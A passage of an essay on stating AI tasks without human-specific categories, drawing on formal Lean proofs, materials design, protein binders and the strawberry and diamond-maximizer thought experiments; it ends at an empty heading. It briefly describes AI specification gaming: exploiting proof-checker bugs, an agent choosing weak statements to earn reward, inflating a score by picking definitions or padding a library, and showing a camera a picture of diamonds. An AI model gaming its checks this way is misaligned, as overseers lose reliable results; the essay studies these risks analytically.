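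A case from southern India is better evidence against Atran's explanation. Irula people distinguished eight kinds of grass in a genus where botanists recognised seven species. DNA tests supported the Irula classification, and the eighth kind is now recognised as the species *Tripogon cope*. A DNA test doesn't depend on how grass looks to people, so this division can be found without relying on human eyesight.

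### Too many kinds of species

Biologists disagree about what a species is. Mayr's best-known definition, from 1942, is that species are groups of populations that can interbreed with one another and are reproductively isolated from other groups. *Systematics and the Origin of Species*, a 2005 volume for his centenary, notes that this definition is now standard in textbooks but led to new disputes. Nobody can test whether two fossils could have interbred, many microbes don't reproduce sexually, and many plants that botanists count as separate species form hybrids. In *Failure of modern species concepts*, Hey counts more than 20 rival concepts.

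The choice of species concept can make a large practical difference. A 2011 book on hoofed mammals used a concept based on ancestry and doubled the number of recognized species in the cattle and antelope family. Critics worried about the consequences for conservation. If two small populations officially belong to different species, the law may forbid crossing them to rescue one from inbreeding.

*Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species* proposes reconciling the definitions by treating species as lineages of populations, which don't need properties such as reproductive isolation to count as species. On this view, biologists share a general idea of what species are, and much of their disagreement is about how to recognise them. That seems plausible, but it doesn't settle how many antelope species there are, because lineages separate gradually and can meet one criterion long before another.

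Mayr's result and the 20 species concepts are compatible. In one forest at one time, most bird species differ from their neighbours in song, plumage, diet, ancestry and choice of mate, so it hardly matters which difference someone uses to tell them apart. Over a continent or a million years, populations shade into one another and these criteria give different answers. A designer can use the names of local birds quite freely in a task about one forest. But a system that has to maximise the number of antelope species in a set of reserves could raise its score just by choosing a concept that splits antelopes into more species, so the designer has to specify which concept to use.

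### Which premise each side must give up

Goodman and Watanabe show that logic and past evidence aren't enough to determine which categories to use, and Dupré shows that different purposes often call for different ones. But the objection also requires that a category chosen to serve an interest be unique to those who have that interest. This is false, because a zoologist and a frightened traveller can both arrive at the category "jaguar" despite their different interests. So even if interests influence every classification, some classifications may not be specifically human.

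The defender of convergence has to replace "any capable learner" in the premise with "nearly all learners within a stated range of aims and abilities", because a learner with strange enough aims could do without almost any category. Someone who agrees with Lewis can still believe that the most robust categories are also nature's own, though a designer can't check this and doesn't need to.

A term that serves many aims usually needs less explanation in a task than one that serves few. "Oxygen" serves nearly any aim that involves chemistry, so a capable model of chemistry is likely to have the category already. "Cedar", as timber merchants use it, serves only a few aims, so the task's designer would have to list the properties of the wood. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the chess pawn as an example of a concept that nobody would form without the game, but "pawn" is still easy to use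 in a specification because the rules of chess define it completely.

The Tzeltal category *bol lu'* is harder because it covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown. A designer could list the poisons, but whether a mushroom is unknown depends on what the Tzeltal have learned rather than on the mushroom's properties, so a mushroom could leave the category without changing. Evaluative words such as "harmful" are harder still, for the same reason as "poison".

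## Mathematical tasks

Mathematicians define most of their terms as completely as the rules of chess define "pawn". A machine that has never encountered the concept of a group can apply it from a definition a few lines long. If we can state any worthwhile tasks without human-specific categories, we should be able to state some mathematical ones that way.

### Stating a task to a proof checker

A task in the proof language Lean consists of definitions, a statement that uses them, and a gap where the proof should go. Here is a small one:

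```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The first two lines define "even". A natural number n is even if there is a natural number k such that n = k + k. "Prop" means that "n is even" is a claim, which can be true or false, and not a number. The next line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, m and n. The line after that assumes that both are even, labels the assumptions hm and hn, and gives the claim to prove, which is that m + n is even. "Sorry" marks the gap. A solver has to replace it with a proof, such as this one:

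```
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines of the proof introduce numbers a and b such that m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and "omega", a routine for simple arithmetic, confirms it.

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements, counts a task as done only if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Of these statements, 1,642 are open research problems.

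No term in the example depends on human interests. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and a "next number" operation, and defines addition by two rules: m + 0 = m, and m + next(n) = next(m + n). Everything else is logic. The names are human conventions, but the kernel would accept the same proof if we replaced "IsEven" with "Q7" throughout.

A solver also gains nothing by being persuasive. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. But a solver could still exploit flaws in the checker, and *Formal Conjectures* mentions a kernel bug, now fixed, that made this possible. A solver could also redefine part of the statement's background and prove a different statement, so the project runs extra programs to catch this and has people inspect the results.

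### Would other learners use the same definitions?

"Natural number" is probably as convergent as any concept, for the reasons Minsky gave about counting. "Group" is a good candidate too. A group is a collection of operations that we can combine, with three properties:

- (a · b) · c = a · (b · c)
- One operation changes nothing.
- Every operation has another that undoes it.

The rotations of a square form a group, and so do the symmetries of a crystal. Whatever its reasons, a learner that studies reversible changes will keep encountering groups.

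Other definitions reflect choices that could easily have gone differently. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, while many textbooks start at 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean also stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. This affects even simple claims:

(n − 1) + 1 = n

The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but it fails for Lean's natural numbers at n = 0, because 0 − 1 is 0 and 0 + 1 is 1.

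The statement includes the definitions, so the machine doesn't have to guess these choices. A machine that started counting at 1 could still correctly apply Lean's definition of "natural number", which includes 0. Convergence therefore matters less in mathematics than for "liquid" or "same fold", and mostly affects how much the designer has to write out.

History has more influence on which definitions are already available. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the conjecture that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal. Lean's main library defined the curves but neither quantity, so nobody could state this famous problem in Lean without first adding the missing definitions.

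### A theorem about polynomials and a check on software

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how much a statement free of human terms can be worth. Take a polynomial p of degree d in any number of variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and suppose that its value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in p when we flip that variable:

Infᵢ(p) = average of (p(x with xᵢ flipped) − p(x))²

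PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes p by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, for the same reason. The conjecture is that, however many variables there are, some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of p.

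Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after looking at its input T times, its probability of saying yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, working out the polynomial that remains, and repeating until the polynomial is nearly constant. If there is always an influential bit to read, this takes few steps. The conjecture therefore implies that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

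The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the conjecture in November 2026, found using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI, the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he didn't yet understand the proof but believed it, partly because of the Lean certificate and partly because other experts had understood it. He also recalled that some people who worked on the conjecture barely cared about quantum computing and just wanted to solve the problem about polynomials, so the statement, like "jaguar", served people with quite different aims.

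The other example has more immediate uses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The project turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the programs built from the tests don't fail on any input up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

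### The solvers still learned from people

These statements contain nothing about people, but the language models that solved them learned from human writing, and this sometimes affects their performance. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, used GPT-5.2 on open problems. The model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problems as easier. Its performance therefore depended partly on a problem's reputation, which is not part of the formal statement.

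A narrower solver may be enough for some of this work. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, proved 48.7% of 100 test statements in *Formal Conjectures*. The best general-purpose model proved 38.6% without tools and 68% with them. But AlphaProof also learned from human-written mathematics, so it isn't a clean example of a system ignorant of people. Nobody has shown that such a system could prove something like the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

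### Proofs of the wrong question

A formal statement can be perfectly clear and still ask something other than what its author meant. Several of the best examples come from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of problems and died in 1996. In its original form, Problem 728 asked whether, for any positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n with a and b both greater than εn such that:

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, and a + b > n + C log n

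When ε is less than 1, we can set b = n. Then a + b − n equals a, so the divisor and the dividend are both a! n!, and any large enough a works. With n = b = 10 and a = 100, the condition becomes "100! 10! divides 10! 100!". This answers the literal question but is mathematically uninteresting.

Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of Erdős Problem #728 on 4 January 2026. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the wording was vague and nobody was sure which version Erdős had intended. Participants in an online forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result and settled on a harder version. It requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which rules out b = n, and a + b − n to lie between two fixed multiples of log n. Barreto's AI tools had produced a formal proof of that version by 6 January.

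Problem 124 is similar. The AI system Aristotle proved it in Lean in November 2025. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive discussion that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten it.

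In both cases the proof was correct and the statement contained no human categories, but the difficulty was deciding what the question should have been. Quanta Magazine reports that when Erdős's wording was unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. A sensible version is partly one that isn't trivial, so the statement itself depended on a judgement about what is worth asking.

Most mismatches are more mundane. *Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 of them. In 140 cases, the person translating the problem misrepresented it, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. In another 103, the translator overlooked how Lean represents mathematical objects. One definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, but Lean also assigns coefficients beyond the polynomial's degree, and these are all 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial could satisfy the definition. In 23 cases the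 original text was accurate but left a convention or hypothesis unstated, and in 16 it misstated what its author intended.

AI translators make such mistakes too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a translator was given the deliberately false claim "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

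Solvers can help find these errors. *Formal Conjectures* regularly has automated provers try to prove and disprove its statements, and people who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in the statements. A suspiciously easy proof often indicates that the statement is wrong. The project also includes 2,144 simple test statements, since a definition that makes an obvious fact false must be faulty. Designers in other fields could similarly have a solver look for trivial ways to satisfy a specification before anyone relies on it, though a person would still have to recognise that a solution is trivial.

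### What counts as an answer?

When the answer to a problem is a number, a set or a function, a solver can be correct without being informative. Suppose we ask which natural numbers are the sum of two squares. A solver could answer "the numbers that are the sum of two squares", and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Mathematicians want to know that a positive number qualifies exactly when every prime factor that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 appears an even number of times. For example, 45 = 3 × 3 × 5 qualifies, since 45 = 36 + 9, but 21 = 3 × 7 doesn't.

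*Formal Conjectures* leaves this judgement to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about what an answer means. A designer can sometimes replace it with a formal rule. If the answer is a number, the rule can require it to be written in ordinary digits, and if the answer is a set, the rule might require a fast test of membership. But testing a large number against the mathematicians' answer generally means factorising it, so a strict enough speed limit would exclude their answer too. They value it mainly because it connects squares to primes, and that is much harder to turn into a rule.

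A yes-or-no conjecture avoids this problem, but people often want more than the answer. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but nobody is going to learn why by reading all of it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) is an exposition of PSI's proof for people who want to understand the argument. It proves a weaker bound than the original to make the key ideas clearer, so any formal measure of strength would rank its theorem below the original.

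### Could a formula pick interesting theorems?

A designer has to define "interesting" only if the system chooses its own problems instead of working on a statement the designer has chosen. Mathematicians have used rough measures of how interesting a problem is. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) suggests the size of the prize as one guide to how much a problem interested Erdős, though this reflects only one mathematician's interests. Erdős offered $500 for the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

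Proof length can be defined without reference to mathematicians. In the Zulip Chat Archive discussion, Buzzard observed that Aristotle's solution to Problem 124 was very short and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. He cited a theorem of logic that the shortest proof of a provable statement can be arbitrarily many times longer than the statement. James Hanson replied that the theorem's examples are artificial, and that nothing rules out a three-page proof of Fermat's last theorem. Hanson seems right, since a long proof can establish something as dull as the value of an enormous sum. Important results can also have short proofs. For example, Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists Alpöge's one-page disproof of one form of the unit distance conjecture.

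Wide use is more promising. Timothy Chow argued in the same discussion that Erdős's problems are famous largely because solving them tends to produce tools for other problems. The 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture fits this, since Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques within days. One way to measure the usefulness of a theorem t is by how much it shortens other proofs:

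use(t) = Σ [len(s) − len(s | t)]

The sum runs over the statements s in some library. len(s) is the length of the shortest proof of s, and len(s | t) is the length of the shortest proof when t is available to use. Nobody can calculate the shortest proofs of hard statements, but known proofs would give an estimate.

Someone still has to choose the library, even though the formula doesn't refer to mathematicians. Nearly two-thirds of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are labelled "number theory", so using it as the library would favour theorems about whole numbers. Using every possible statement up to some length would remove the human choice but fill the library with trivial statements. The ugly duckling theorem has the same gap, because someone has to supply the weights. A system that chose both the theorems and the library could also raise its score by adding thousands of trivial statements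 that one of its chosen theorems shortens.

So wide use could probably define a kind of mathematical importance without relying on mathematicians' opinions, but only relative to a collection of problems. If the same theorem were widely used in many different collections, there would be good reason to think it is important to more than human mathematicians.

### "Cannot crash" and "does what users want"

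Anthropic's software proofs concern a property that is easy to state without referring to users. A program has a memory error if, for example, it writes outside the memory set aside for it. Stating this property requires a model of the chip's instructions and of how the operating system allocates memory. Both are human conventions, but engineers can write them down in full. Keles (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026) points out that someone still has to check that the model matches the real machine.

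Proving that a library never crashes also doesn't show that it does its job. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. Ruling that out requires a statement of what the output should be, which an existing document sometimes provides. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the published standard for the format.

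Often there is no such document, and someone has to choose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several processes use at once. Before proving anything, its designers have to decide whether they care about memory safety, strict first-in-first-out order or something else. If an AI agent writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded for finishing the proof, it has a reason to choose a weak statement. People can reduce this risk by writing or reviewing the statement themselves.

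Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which has a simple job that engineers can define mathematically. A user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. He would therefore name the verified properties of a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified".

Even a component whose task can be stated mostly without human-specific categories depends partly on what its users want. For example, a decompressor can follow the format's standard perfectly and still fill a disk by expanding a small file. Most users would want it to stop at some point, and that point depends on how much space they have and what they expected to find in the file.

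## Physical and chemical tasks

The designer of a physical or chemical task usually has to write the standard for success, whereas a decompressor has a published standard to meet. The result is a piece of matter, so nothing like Lean's kernel can certify it. However, energy, volume and temperature are among the best candidates for convergent terms, and a system that knows only about atoms could plausibly have all three.

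Splitting a specification into parts makes it easier to check whether it stays within that vocabulary. For example, a designer who needs a coolant might write: "Find a liquid that absorbs at least 3 joules per gram per kelvin, from 250 to 350 K at a pressure of 100 kPa, and that removes less than a micrometre of aluminium a year. Stop after 1,000 candidates."

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
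| System | A liquid |
| Target quantity | Heat absorbed per gram per kelvin |
| Required value | At least 3 joules |
| Conditions | The range of temperature, and the pressure |
| Side constraints | The limit on corrosion |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 candidates |

Every part of the specification is physical, so a machine can work out that water fails because it freezes at 273 K, without knowing what a car is. If the designer had written "safe to handle" instead of the corrosion limit, the machine would need to know about people to apply the specification, even with the other five parts unchanged.

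### The lowest-energy arrangement of some atoms

Probably the cleanest task in chemistry is to take a given collection of atoms and find the arrangement with the lowest energy:

minimise E(r₁, r₂, …, r_N)

Here rᵢ is the position of atom i. For a crystal, the search also covers the size and shape of the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats. Quantum mechanics determines the answer regardless of human preferences.

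The phrase still omits two conditions, both of which a designer can state in physical terms. Carbon atoms settle into graphite at ordinary pressure and diamond at high enough pressure, so the designer has to specify the pressure. The designer also has to specify that the nuclei of the "given atoms" stay unchanged. Two carbon nuclei that fuse into one magnesium nucleus release about 14 million electronvolts, while breaking a chemical bond takes only a few, so a system that took the phrase literally would look for its answer among nuclear reactions.

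The stopping rule is harder, because a solver can show that one arrangement has less energy than another but usually can't show that no better one exists. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thorough random search of the compounds of just three elements can take hundreds of thousands of quantum-mechanical calculations. The paper's model, MatterGen, generates likely crystals directly. For sets of five elements, it found more of the lowest-energy structures from 10,240 samples than random search did from about 600,000. This only makes the search more efficient, so the designer still has to limit the number of calculations. That limit can at least be stated without reference to human interests, as in "the lowest energy found in 100,000 calculations."

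Chemists usually also want to know whether a material is stable, which means comparing it with other compounds of the same elements. Suppose the compounds A₃B and AB₃ have energies of −0.40 and −0.60 eV per atom, relative to the pure elements. An equal mixture of the two has the same composition as the compound AB and an energy of −0.50 eV per atom. If AB has an energy of −0.45, it could lower its energy by 0.05 eV per atom by separating into the other two. Chemists say AB lies 0.05 eV per atom above the convex hull, the line through the most stable known compounds.

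Zeni and colleagues count a material as stable if it lies within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull. About three-quarters of MatterGen's structures met this threshold with hulls calculated from either of two databases. But 13% lay below the hull from the smaller database, and only 3% lay below the hull from the larger one. So whether a material is "on the hull" depends partly on which compounds people have already calculated. Even for the well-explored combination of vanadium, strontium and oxygen, MatterGen found three new structures on the hull. A task designer can specify a fixed database, which makes the term refer to human records, or ask for the true hull, which is purely physical but unknown. "New" also refers to human records, since it means absent from them.

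The energies are also a proxy, because they are calculated. Fast machine-learned approximations are a particular worry. Edamadaka and colleagues show that one made larger errors on structures unlike its training data, and a search for new materials leads to such structures. Zeni and colleagues therefore used a fast model to filter candidates and slower quantum-mechanical calculations to check those that remained.

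### A crystal with a chosen stiffness or magnetism

MatterGen, from Microsoft Research, is close to a domain-restricted system. It was trained on crystals and their calculated properties, with no human writing. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. During training, the researchers scramble known crystals by blanking out elements, moving atoms and distorting the unit cell, and the network learns to undo these changes in small steps. To generate a crystal, it starts from pure noise and applies those steps repeatedly.

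Zeni and colleagues trained the base model on 607,683 structures with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell. They then added small modules and trained them on crystals with known values for some property, so that a user can request a particular value.

One of the properties was the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides:

K = −V · dP/dV

V is volume and P is pressure. At K = 400 gigapascals (GPa), reducing the material's volume by 1% takes about 4 GPa, roughly 40,000 times atmospheric pressure. Only two of the 5,000 labelled materials were that stiff. With a limit of 180 quantum-mechanical checks, MatterGen found 106 new structures above 400 GPa, while screening a list of existing candidates found 40.

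Another target was magnetic density, which *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) defines as the unit cell's total magnetic moment divided by its volume. MatterGen found up to 18 new structures above 0.2 Bohr magnetons per cubic ångström, again with 180 checks.

Both requests use only physical terms, but neither quite describes a material the designers would want to use. A superhard material has to resist changes of shape as well as volume. Pure iron has a magnetic density of about 0.19 but makes a poor permanent magnet, because a weak opposing field can reverse its magnetization. MatterGen's magnetic labels also rest on the assumption that all the atomic moments in a crystal point the same way. In some materials, neighbouring moments point in opposite directions and cancel, so a crystal could be labelled with a high magnetic density but have no overall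 magnetism.

Zeni and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and a designer could fix it by adding more physics. For example, the designer can replace "permanent magnet" with a minimum opposing field that the material must withstand, up to a stated temperature. It is hard to remember every such requirement. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* uses an AI agent, SAGA, for this. SAGA receives the goal in ordinary words and has to propose relevant properties that earlier rounds missed. It could catch the iron problem, but only by using information about what people use magnets for. A designer who wants a system without knowledge of people has to find the omissions unaided or use a separate system that models people.

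Zeni and colleagues also tried to make some of MatterGen's crystals. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four stiffness targets, filtered them down to 75 and chose four after expert review. One synthesis worked, producing TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its target stiffness was 200 GPa and its calculated stiffness was 222 GPa. Measurements gave an average of 158 GPa and a best value of 169 GPa, about 15% below the target. They prefer the best value because the sample was a powder that probably contained gaps. That seems reasonable, but their claim to be within 20% of the target holds for the best measurement and narrowly fails for the average. A specification of "200 GPa, within 20%" should therefore include how to measure the stiffness.

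### How world trade enters a crystal's specification

Many strong magnets contain rare earth elements, whose supply is risky. Zeni and colleagues therefore gave MatterGen a second target alongside magnetic density, a low score on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). Economists use this index to measure how few sellers dominate a market. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) explains the version for materials. For each element, take each country's percentage share of production or of reserves, and add up the squares:

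HHI = Σ (share of country i)²

If three countries hold 60%, 30% and 10% of an element's reserves, the element's score is the sum of the squared percentages, 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. An element spread evenly over ten countries scores 1,000. A crystal's score is the average of its elements' scores, weighted by their share of its mass. A crystal that is 20% the first element and 80% the second by mass scores 1,720, which is above the usual limit of 1,500 for low risk.

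If prospectors find new deposits and the three shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, the element's score falls to 3,400 and the crystal's to 1,480. The crystal now passes, although it has not physically changed.

The limit of 1,500 also comes from people. *MatterGen* (2023), the preprint of the same study, attributes it to the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which used it to classify markets. The agencies revise these thresholds, and in December 2023 they lowered the one for a "highly concentrated" market from 2,500 to 1,800.

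The choice between production and reserves depends on what the buyer wants. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate crystals, weights reserves at 0.75 and production at 0.25 because it prioritizes long-term security of supply over short-term market changes. A manufacturer that needs magnets next spring might reverse those weights. The benchmark also assigns the maximum risk to any element missing from its tables, which is cautious but not based on data about the element.

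None of this mattered for MatterGen, which received the index as a number. When Zeni and colleagues asked for a score of 1,250, cobalt and gadolinium were almost absent from the resulting magnets. As with the transit formula, people had already put the human content into a form that a machine could use without understanding it. A designer can do this with any table of scores, and the machine needs no information about mines or borders, but someone who knows about them has to keep the table up to date.

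### A protein that binds a target

A binder is a protein designed to stick to a particular target, often a human protein involved in a disease. Like haemoglobin, the target is human-referring, and a task can give its amino-acid sequence instead of its name. There is some reason to expect protein models to share the relevant concepts, because Edamadaka and colleagues found that models trained on protein sequences and models trained on protein structures agree nearly twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs of small-molecule models.

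The usual measure of binding strength is the dissociation constant:

K_d = [P][B] / [PB]

[P] and [B] are the concentrations of free target and free binder, and [PB] is the concentration of the two bound together. The occupied fraction of the target is [B] / ([B] + K_d). With a K_d of 10 nanomolar, 10 nanomolar of free binder occupies half the target and 90 nanomolar occupies 90% of it. A smaller K_d means stronger binding.

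Programs have become good at designing proteins that bind a chosen target. In 2023, about 19% of the tested designs from the University of Washington's RFdiffusion bound their targets. BindCraft, published in 2025 by a team based mainly in Lausanne, had success rates between 10% and 100% depending on the target, and some of its binders had a K_d in the nanomolar range. BindCraft repeatedly adjusts a binder's sequence to improve the structure that AlphaFold2 predicts for the binder and target together. Researchers then measure the actual binding in the laboratory.

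Strong binding to the target is not enough, because a protein that sticks to everything would also meet that requirement. The designer can list other proteins and require a K_d above, say, 10 micromolar for each. The designer might also specify the temperature, acidity and saltiness of human blood. These conditions come from human bodies, but a chemist can reproduce them in a test tube.

"Drug-like" is a different sort of requirement, although chemists also attach numbers to it. The best-known version is the rule of five, published in 1997 by Christopher Lipinski and colleagues at Pfizer. Under this rule, a molecule is likely to be poorly absorbed if it breaks more than one of four limits, including a maximum mass of 500 daltons. A binder of 80 amino acids has a mass of about 9,000 daltons. Insulin, at about 5,800, also exceeds the limit, but it has kept people alive for a century because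 they inject it. The rule describes drugs that people can swallow, which they mostly prefer to injections.

A designer could restate much of drug-likeness as physical tests on human material. One test might require that half the binder survive for ten hours in blood plasma, and another that it not activate human immune cells in a stated assay. The rest is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit, which can't be settled by measuring the molecule. For example, a person with cancer may accept nausea that a person with hay fever would not.

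### Two identical strawberries

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used a task that sounds purely physical. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares describes it as a task in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical at the level of cells but not of molecules, on a plate "and then do nothing else." Soares says that the copying requires the AI to be capable, that getting strawberries instead of something else shows that people can direct it, and that doing nothing else shows that it is corrigible (it doesn't resist human correction) or has some equivalent virtue.

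"Identical at the level of cells" can be made fairly exact. Match the cells of one strawberry one to one with the cells of the other, so that matched cells have the same type and the same neighbours, and require for each cell c:

|position of c − position of its match| ≤ ε

As with crystals, the designer has to choose the tolerance ε. The designer also has to decide which molecular facts count, because a cell's type depends on its molecules. For example, the specification might require matching cells to have the same genes switched on, but not to have each protein in the same place. The two fruits will also become less alike as their cells age and dry out, so the specification needs a time, such as the moment when both are first on the plate.

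The easiest pair of "strawberries" to match might be two tiny fruits from a plant engineered to have as few cells as possible, and someone would then have to decide whether they counted as strawberries. Supplying an ordinary strawberry to copy avoids that question. This works because the task doesn't require the fruit to be useful. *identify goal concept*, an essay on pointing an AI at the right concept, considers the task of giving a strawberry to someone named Sally. In that task, "strawberry" has to exclude plastic and poisonous ones, so its meaning depends on what Sally wants to do with the fruit.

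The physical reading fails for the instruction to "do nothing else". Any method has side effects, since the atoms must come from somewhere and the equipment will warm the room. Nobody minds these effects, and the instruction can't forbid them, so it must mean something like "do nothing else that matters". Soares allows that an AI might pass by being aligned to "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a similar strawberry task is not a natural concept, because "undesirable side effects" contains so much complexity. She thought that having an AI work out what its user wants might be easier. Yudkowsky replied that learning human preferences safely would be far harder than training corrigibility. Both could be right, because a notion can contain a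 lot of human detail and still be easier to convey than everything people want.

### The parts side by side

The table marks each part of the four tasks. The marks ignore units such as gigapascals, which have physical definitions, like the metre.

| Part | Lowest-energy arrangement | Low-supply-risk magnet | Drug-like binder | Two strawberries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Convergent | Convergent | Human-referring (a human protein) | Convergent among learners of plant life, or supplied as a sample |
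| Target quantity | Convergent (energy) | Convergent (magnetic density) | Convergent (K_d) | Convergent, given a rule for matching cells |
| Required value | Convergent (the minimum) | Convergent | Convergent | Convergent, given a tolerance |
| Conditions | Convergent (pressure) | Convergent (temperature) | Human-referring (blood) | Convergent (a moment in time) |
| Side constraints | Convergent (nuclei unchanged) | Convention-dependent and interest-relative (supply risk) | Interest-relative ("drug-like") | Interest-relative (no other effects that matter) |
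| Stopping rule | Convergent (a budget) | Convergent (a budget) | Convergent (a measured K_d) | Interest-relative ("do nothing else") |

The lowest-energy task and a request for a crystal of a given stiffness can be stated entirely without human-specific categories. So can a request for a selective binder, once the designer has supplied the target, the proteins to avoid and the conditions in blood. The low-risk magnet, the drug-like binder and the strawberry task also look physical, and their target quantities are, but their constraints rely on human-specific categories. These constraints are easy to overlook because they often take up only a few words.

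### A goal made of atoms

Each "convergent" rating in the table depends on the machine's model of the world containing atoms, or something that corresponds to them. The machine might replace that model as its understanding of physics improves. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* isolates this difficulty with the problem of writing a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. The goal contains almost no human values, so any remaining difficulty must have another source.

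Arbital defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

A precise definition can misclassify some cases and still be safe to maximise. The diamond definition, for example, counts the central carbon atom in a molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, because it is bonded to four others. This mistake is harmless because only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, while nearly all of those in a large diamond do. The highest scores therefore go to something people would call diamond, as Arbital requires.

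The LessWrong reference entry *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical case in which programmers wrote such a goal before anyone knew that atoms have parts. (An "ontology" here is the set of basic things in a model of the world.) Their machine's model treats carbon as a basic kind of object, and the goal counts carbon objects attached to four others. Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. People would simply conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus some electrons.

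A machine that can consider only worlds made of basic atoms can't draw that conclusion. Its simplest remaining explanation is that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of basic atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that imaginary computer. Its actions would be hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect them to produce diamonds.

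Defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings would avoid the problem, since a camera's output stays the same whichever theory is used to explain it. But a machine with the goal of seeing diamonds can achieve it by putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera.

### De Blanc's map from the new model to the old

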